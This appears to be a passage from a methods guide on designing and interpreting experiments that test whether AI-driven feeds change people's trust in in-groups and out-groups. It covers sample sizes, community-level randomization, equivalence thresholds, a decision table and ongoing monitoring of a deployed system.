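Because R is a difference, it changes only by the gap between the effects on out-group and in-group trust. If O and I have the same SD and correlate at r, then

change in R, in SDs of R = (change in O − change in I) / √(2 × (1 − r))

where the changes in O and I are in SDs of those scores. When r is 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1. The table shows how many people researchers would then need to detect a change in R if out-group trust fell by 0.062 SD.

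| Change in in-group trust (SD) | Change in R (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.031 | −0.093 | 1,800 |
| No change | −0.062 | 4,080 |
| Falls by 0.031 | −0.031 | 16,300 |
| Falls by 0.047 | −0.016 | 65,300 |

The third row is plausible, since a feed that makes people warier of strangers might make them slightly warier of everyone. An experiment with 4,080 people per group would probably detect the fall in out-group trust but miss the narrowing. A higher correlation between the two scores would reduce the sample the third row requires, to about 9,800 people per group if r were 0.7.

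Null results on R from small experiments will therefore often be uninformative. Researchers who can't afford 16,000 people per group can still measure O well and report that they don't know whether the radius changed.

### Sample size for whole communities

Experiments that randomize communities need more people than those that randomize individuals, because neighbours resemble each other and each additional one adds less information. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation in trust that lies between communities rather than within them. At 0, neighbours are no more alike than people from different communities, and at 1 everyone in a community gives the same answer.

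If researchers survey m people in each community and the intraclass correlation is ρ, they must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 people per community and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. Each group therefore needs about 8,090 people instead of 4,080, or 162 communities.

Even if researchers surveyed thousands of people in each community, they would still need about 82 communities per group. To detect the narrowing in the third row of the table above, they would need about 650 communities with 50 people surveyed in each, assuming that R has the same intraclass correlation.

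The value of 0.02 is an assumption, and published figures suggest it is cautious for cities. *Trust is in the eye of the beholder* found intraclass correlations below 0.002 for general, in-group and out-group trust. At 0.002, 90 communities per group would be enough. But some places differ much more. In California, 46% of people in the San Francisco area say most people can be trusted, compared with 24% in Riverside, according to Silver and colleagues. If half the communities in a study resembled San Francisco and half Riverside, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.05, and the study would need about 280 communities per group.

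Trust may vary more between small neighbourhoods than between cities. In *Neighborhood differences in social capital in Ghent (Belgium)*, average generalized trust ranged from 12.7 to 21.3 across 42 neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood had only about 18 respondents, so some of that range must be due to chance. Researchers should estimate the intraclass correlation from an earlier survey of the same kind of community before fixing the sample size.

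Spillover could change how many communities these experiments need. If friends' reactions doubled the effect to 0.124 SD, about 40 communities per group would be enough, but if they weakened it, even 162 would be too few.

### Fixing the smallest change that matters

With enough people, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including differences too small to matter. Researchers therefore need to decide how small a difference would be negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends justifying this threshold on practical grounds before seeing the data. Otherwise, a company or its critics could set the threshold just above or just below the measured harm to get the conclusion they want.

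The table compares four possible thresholds. It assumes that trust follows a bell curve and that 34% of people say most people can be trusted, as in recent US surveys. The fourth column uses the average US decline of 0.26 percentage points a year from 1972 to 2018. The last column gives the number of people needed for 80% power to show that an effect is smaller than the threshold, if the true effect is zero.

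| Threshold (SD) | Points on the 100-point scale | Fall in the share who trust (percentage points) | Years of US decline | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 4 | 19,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7 | 6,900 |
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 14 | 1,700 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 27 | 430 |

A threshold of 0.05 SD seems reasonable for a system that reaches most of a population. A feed that caused seven years' worth of decline in trust within a few months would matter, even though no individual user would notice it. For a minor feature with few users, 0.10 SD may be enough. A threshold of 0.20 SD would be hard to defend for a large platform, since a drop equal to more than half of the US decline since 1972 would count as negligible.

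Trust has changed faster in some other countries, and often upwards. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), the share of people who said most people can be trusted had fallen since 2020 from 50% to 44% in France (about 0.03 SD a year) and risen from 59% to 72% in Germany (about 0.07 SD a year). Trust rose in 17 of the 23 countries with an earlier figure from 2020 or 2024, and fell in three. *Trust in a changing world* (Justino and Samarin, 2025) also describes mixed trends in trust between people worldwide, alongside a sharp fall in trust in institutions. Because trends differ this much between countries, a threshold based on the US decline is only a convention.

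Differences between countries are much larger than any of the thresholds. In 2025, 73% of Canadians and 55% of Americans gave the trusting answer, a gap of about 0.5 SD. The gap between Sweden (83%) and Turkey (14%) was about 2 SD. These gaps are a poor standard for judging harm, because they reflect long histories and no feed could plausibly produce them in a year. A fall of 0.05 SD could be worth preventing even though it is only a tenth of the gap between Canada and the United States.

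The American figures also show how much the wording matters. In the international survey, where the alternative to "most people can be trusted" was that most people can't be, 55% of Americans gave the trusting answer, compared with 34% when the alternative was about being careful. That difference is as large as the gap between Canada and the United States. A threshold therefore makes sense only for one question, asked the same way throughout. R needs its own threshold. On Kammas and Sarantides's measure, 0.05 SD of R is about 0.012 on the scale from 0 to 1.

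### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result does not show that an AI system has no effect, though Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often draw this kind of conclusion. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect at least as large as the threshold, in either direction. Psychologists adopted these tests partly to interpret failed replications. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of Daryl Bem's experiments, which had seemed to show that people could predict the future.

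Researchers check whether the whole confidence interval, meaning the range of effects compatible with the data, lies between minus and plus the threshold. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) explains that this test at the 5% level uses the 90% interval. The usual test against zero uses the 95% interval. The table applies both tests to four invented studies, with a threshold of 0.05 SD.

| People per group | Estimate (SD) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
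|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.08 | Nothing either way |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | −0.048 to 0.008 | −0.043 to 0.003 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 20,000 | −0.03 | −0.050 to −0.010 | −0.046 to −0.014 | A real fall, but too small to matter |
| 10,000 | −0.09 | −0.118 to −0.062 | −0.113 to −0.067 | A fall large enough to matter |

The top two studies have the same estimate, and neither result is significant. Only the larger study is evidence that the system is harmless, because the smaller one is compatible with a loss of trust as large as the decline in US trust over decades.

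The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's trust result has a 90% interval from 0.014 to 0.110 SD, so the true effect could be well below 0.05 SD or twice that figure.

If researchers didn't set a threshold beforehand, they can still report which effects their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does this for a non-significant estimate of −0.088 SD. The data excluded only effects of 0.174 SD or more, so smaller effects remain possible.

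### What each combination of results means

The decision table applies to differences between randomly assigned groups. A result is "negligible" if it passes the equivalence test, even if it is statistically significant. "Falls" and "rises" mean a statistically significant change that does not pass that test, and "unclear" covers everything else.

| O | I | R | What researchers may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
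| Falls | Negligible | Falls | The radius narrowed because people lost trust in out-groups. |
| Falls | Rises | Falls | The radius narrowed because people lost trust in out-groups and gained trust in their own circle. |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | People trusted everyone less, and the radius also narrowed. |
| Falls | Unclear | Falls | The radius narrowed and people lost trust in out-groups. In-group trust may have changed too. |
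| Falls | Falls | Negligible | People trusted everyone less, without a meaningful narrowing. |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | People trusted everyone less, especially their own circle. The rise in R is not a benefit. |
| Falls | Any result | Unclear | People lost trust in out-groups. Whether the radius narrowed is unknown. |
| Negligible | Rises | Falls | The radius narrowed because people gained trust in their own circle, with no meaningful loss of trust in out-groups. |
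| Negligible | Falls | Rises | People lost trust in their own circle. The rise in R is not a benefit. |
| Negligible | Negligible | Falls | Small changes in O and I added up to a narrowing. |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | People trusted everyone more, especially their own circle. |
| Rises | Rises | Negligible | People trusted everyone more, without a meaningful widening. |
| Rises | Rises or negligible | Rises | The radius widened because people gained trust in out-groups. |
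| Rises | Falls | Rises | The radius widened, but partly because people lost trust in their own circle. |
| Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Any average effect on these people, over this period, was too small to matter. |
| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The study was too small to support a claim. |

The claim in the top row requires a fall in O, a fall in R and a negligible change in I. If each test has 80% power, the chance of getting all three results could be as low as 40%. With 90% power for each, it is at least 70%. For the fall in O, 90% power would mean replacing 15.7 with 21 in the formula, which gives about 5,500 people per group. Researchers should also check that in-group trust was not stuck at the top of the scale.

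### Judging a published claim

A reader can test most claims about AI and trust with these questions:

1. Did the same people answer questions about both their own circle and out-groups? If not, the study can't show a change in R.
2. Did researchers assign the AI system at random, and what did the comparison group have instead?
3. Did the researchers choose the outcome and the smallest change that matters before they saw the data?
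4. Does the confidence interval exclude zero, the threshold, both or neither?
5. Did similar numbers and kinds of people drop out of each group, and did everyone answer in the same way, online or in person?
6. Do the results and the conclusions agree? Those of Ozkok and colleagues on internet use and trust do not.

*Digital media use intensity, cross-border relational ties and generalized social trust*, a study from China, shows how to apply these questions. People who used digital media one SD more than average were 0.068 SD less trusting, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. The result is highly significant and about the same size as the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But media use was not randomly assigned, so distrustful people may simply have used more digital media. The outcome was generalized trust, so R is unknown. The study supports only the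 claim that heavier users trusted people slightly less.

### Monitoring a live system

A company that wants to know whether its own system is damaging trust can use a simpler test, because only a fall would be a reason to act. It can test whether any fall is smaller than the threshold, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls a non-inferiority claim. With a threshold of 0.05 SD, the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect must lie above −0.05 SD. If the system has no true effect, the study needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

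- Keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for at least a year, and survey new random samples from both groups.
- Test O and I as well as R.
- Confirm any alarm with a second survey before acting. If a company checks a harmless system every month and reacts to any significant fall, it has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.
- Compare the current version with the old one, as well as with last month's. Four updates that each lower trust by 0.02 SD would all pass a threshold of 0.05 SD, but together they would lower it by 0.08 SD.
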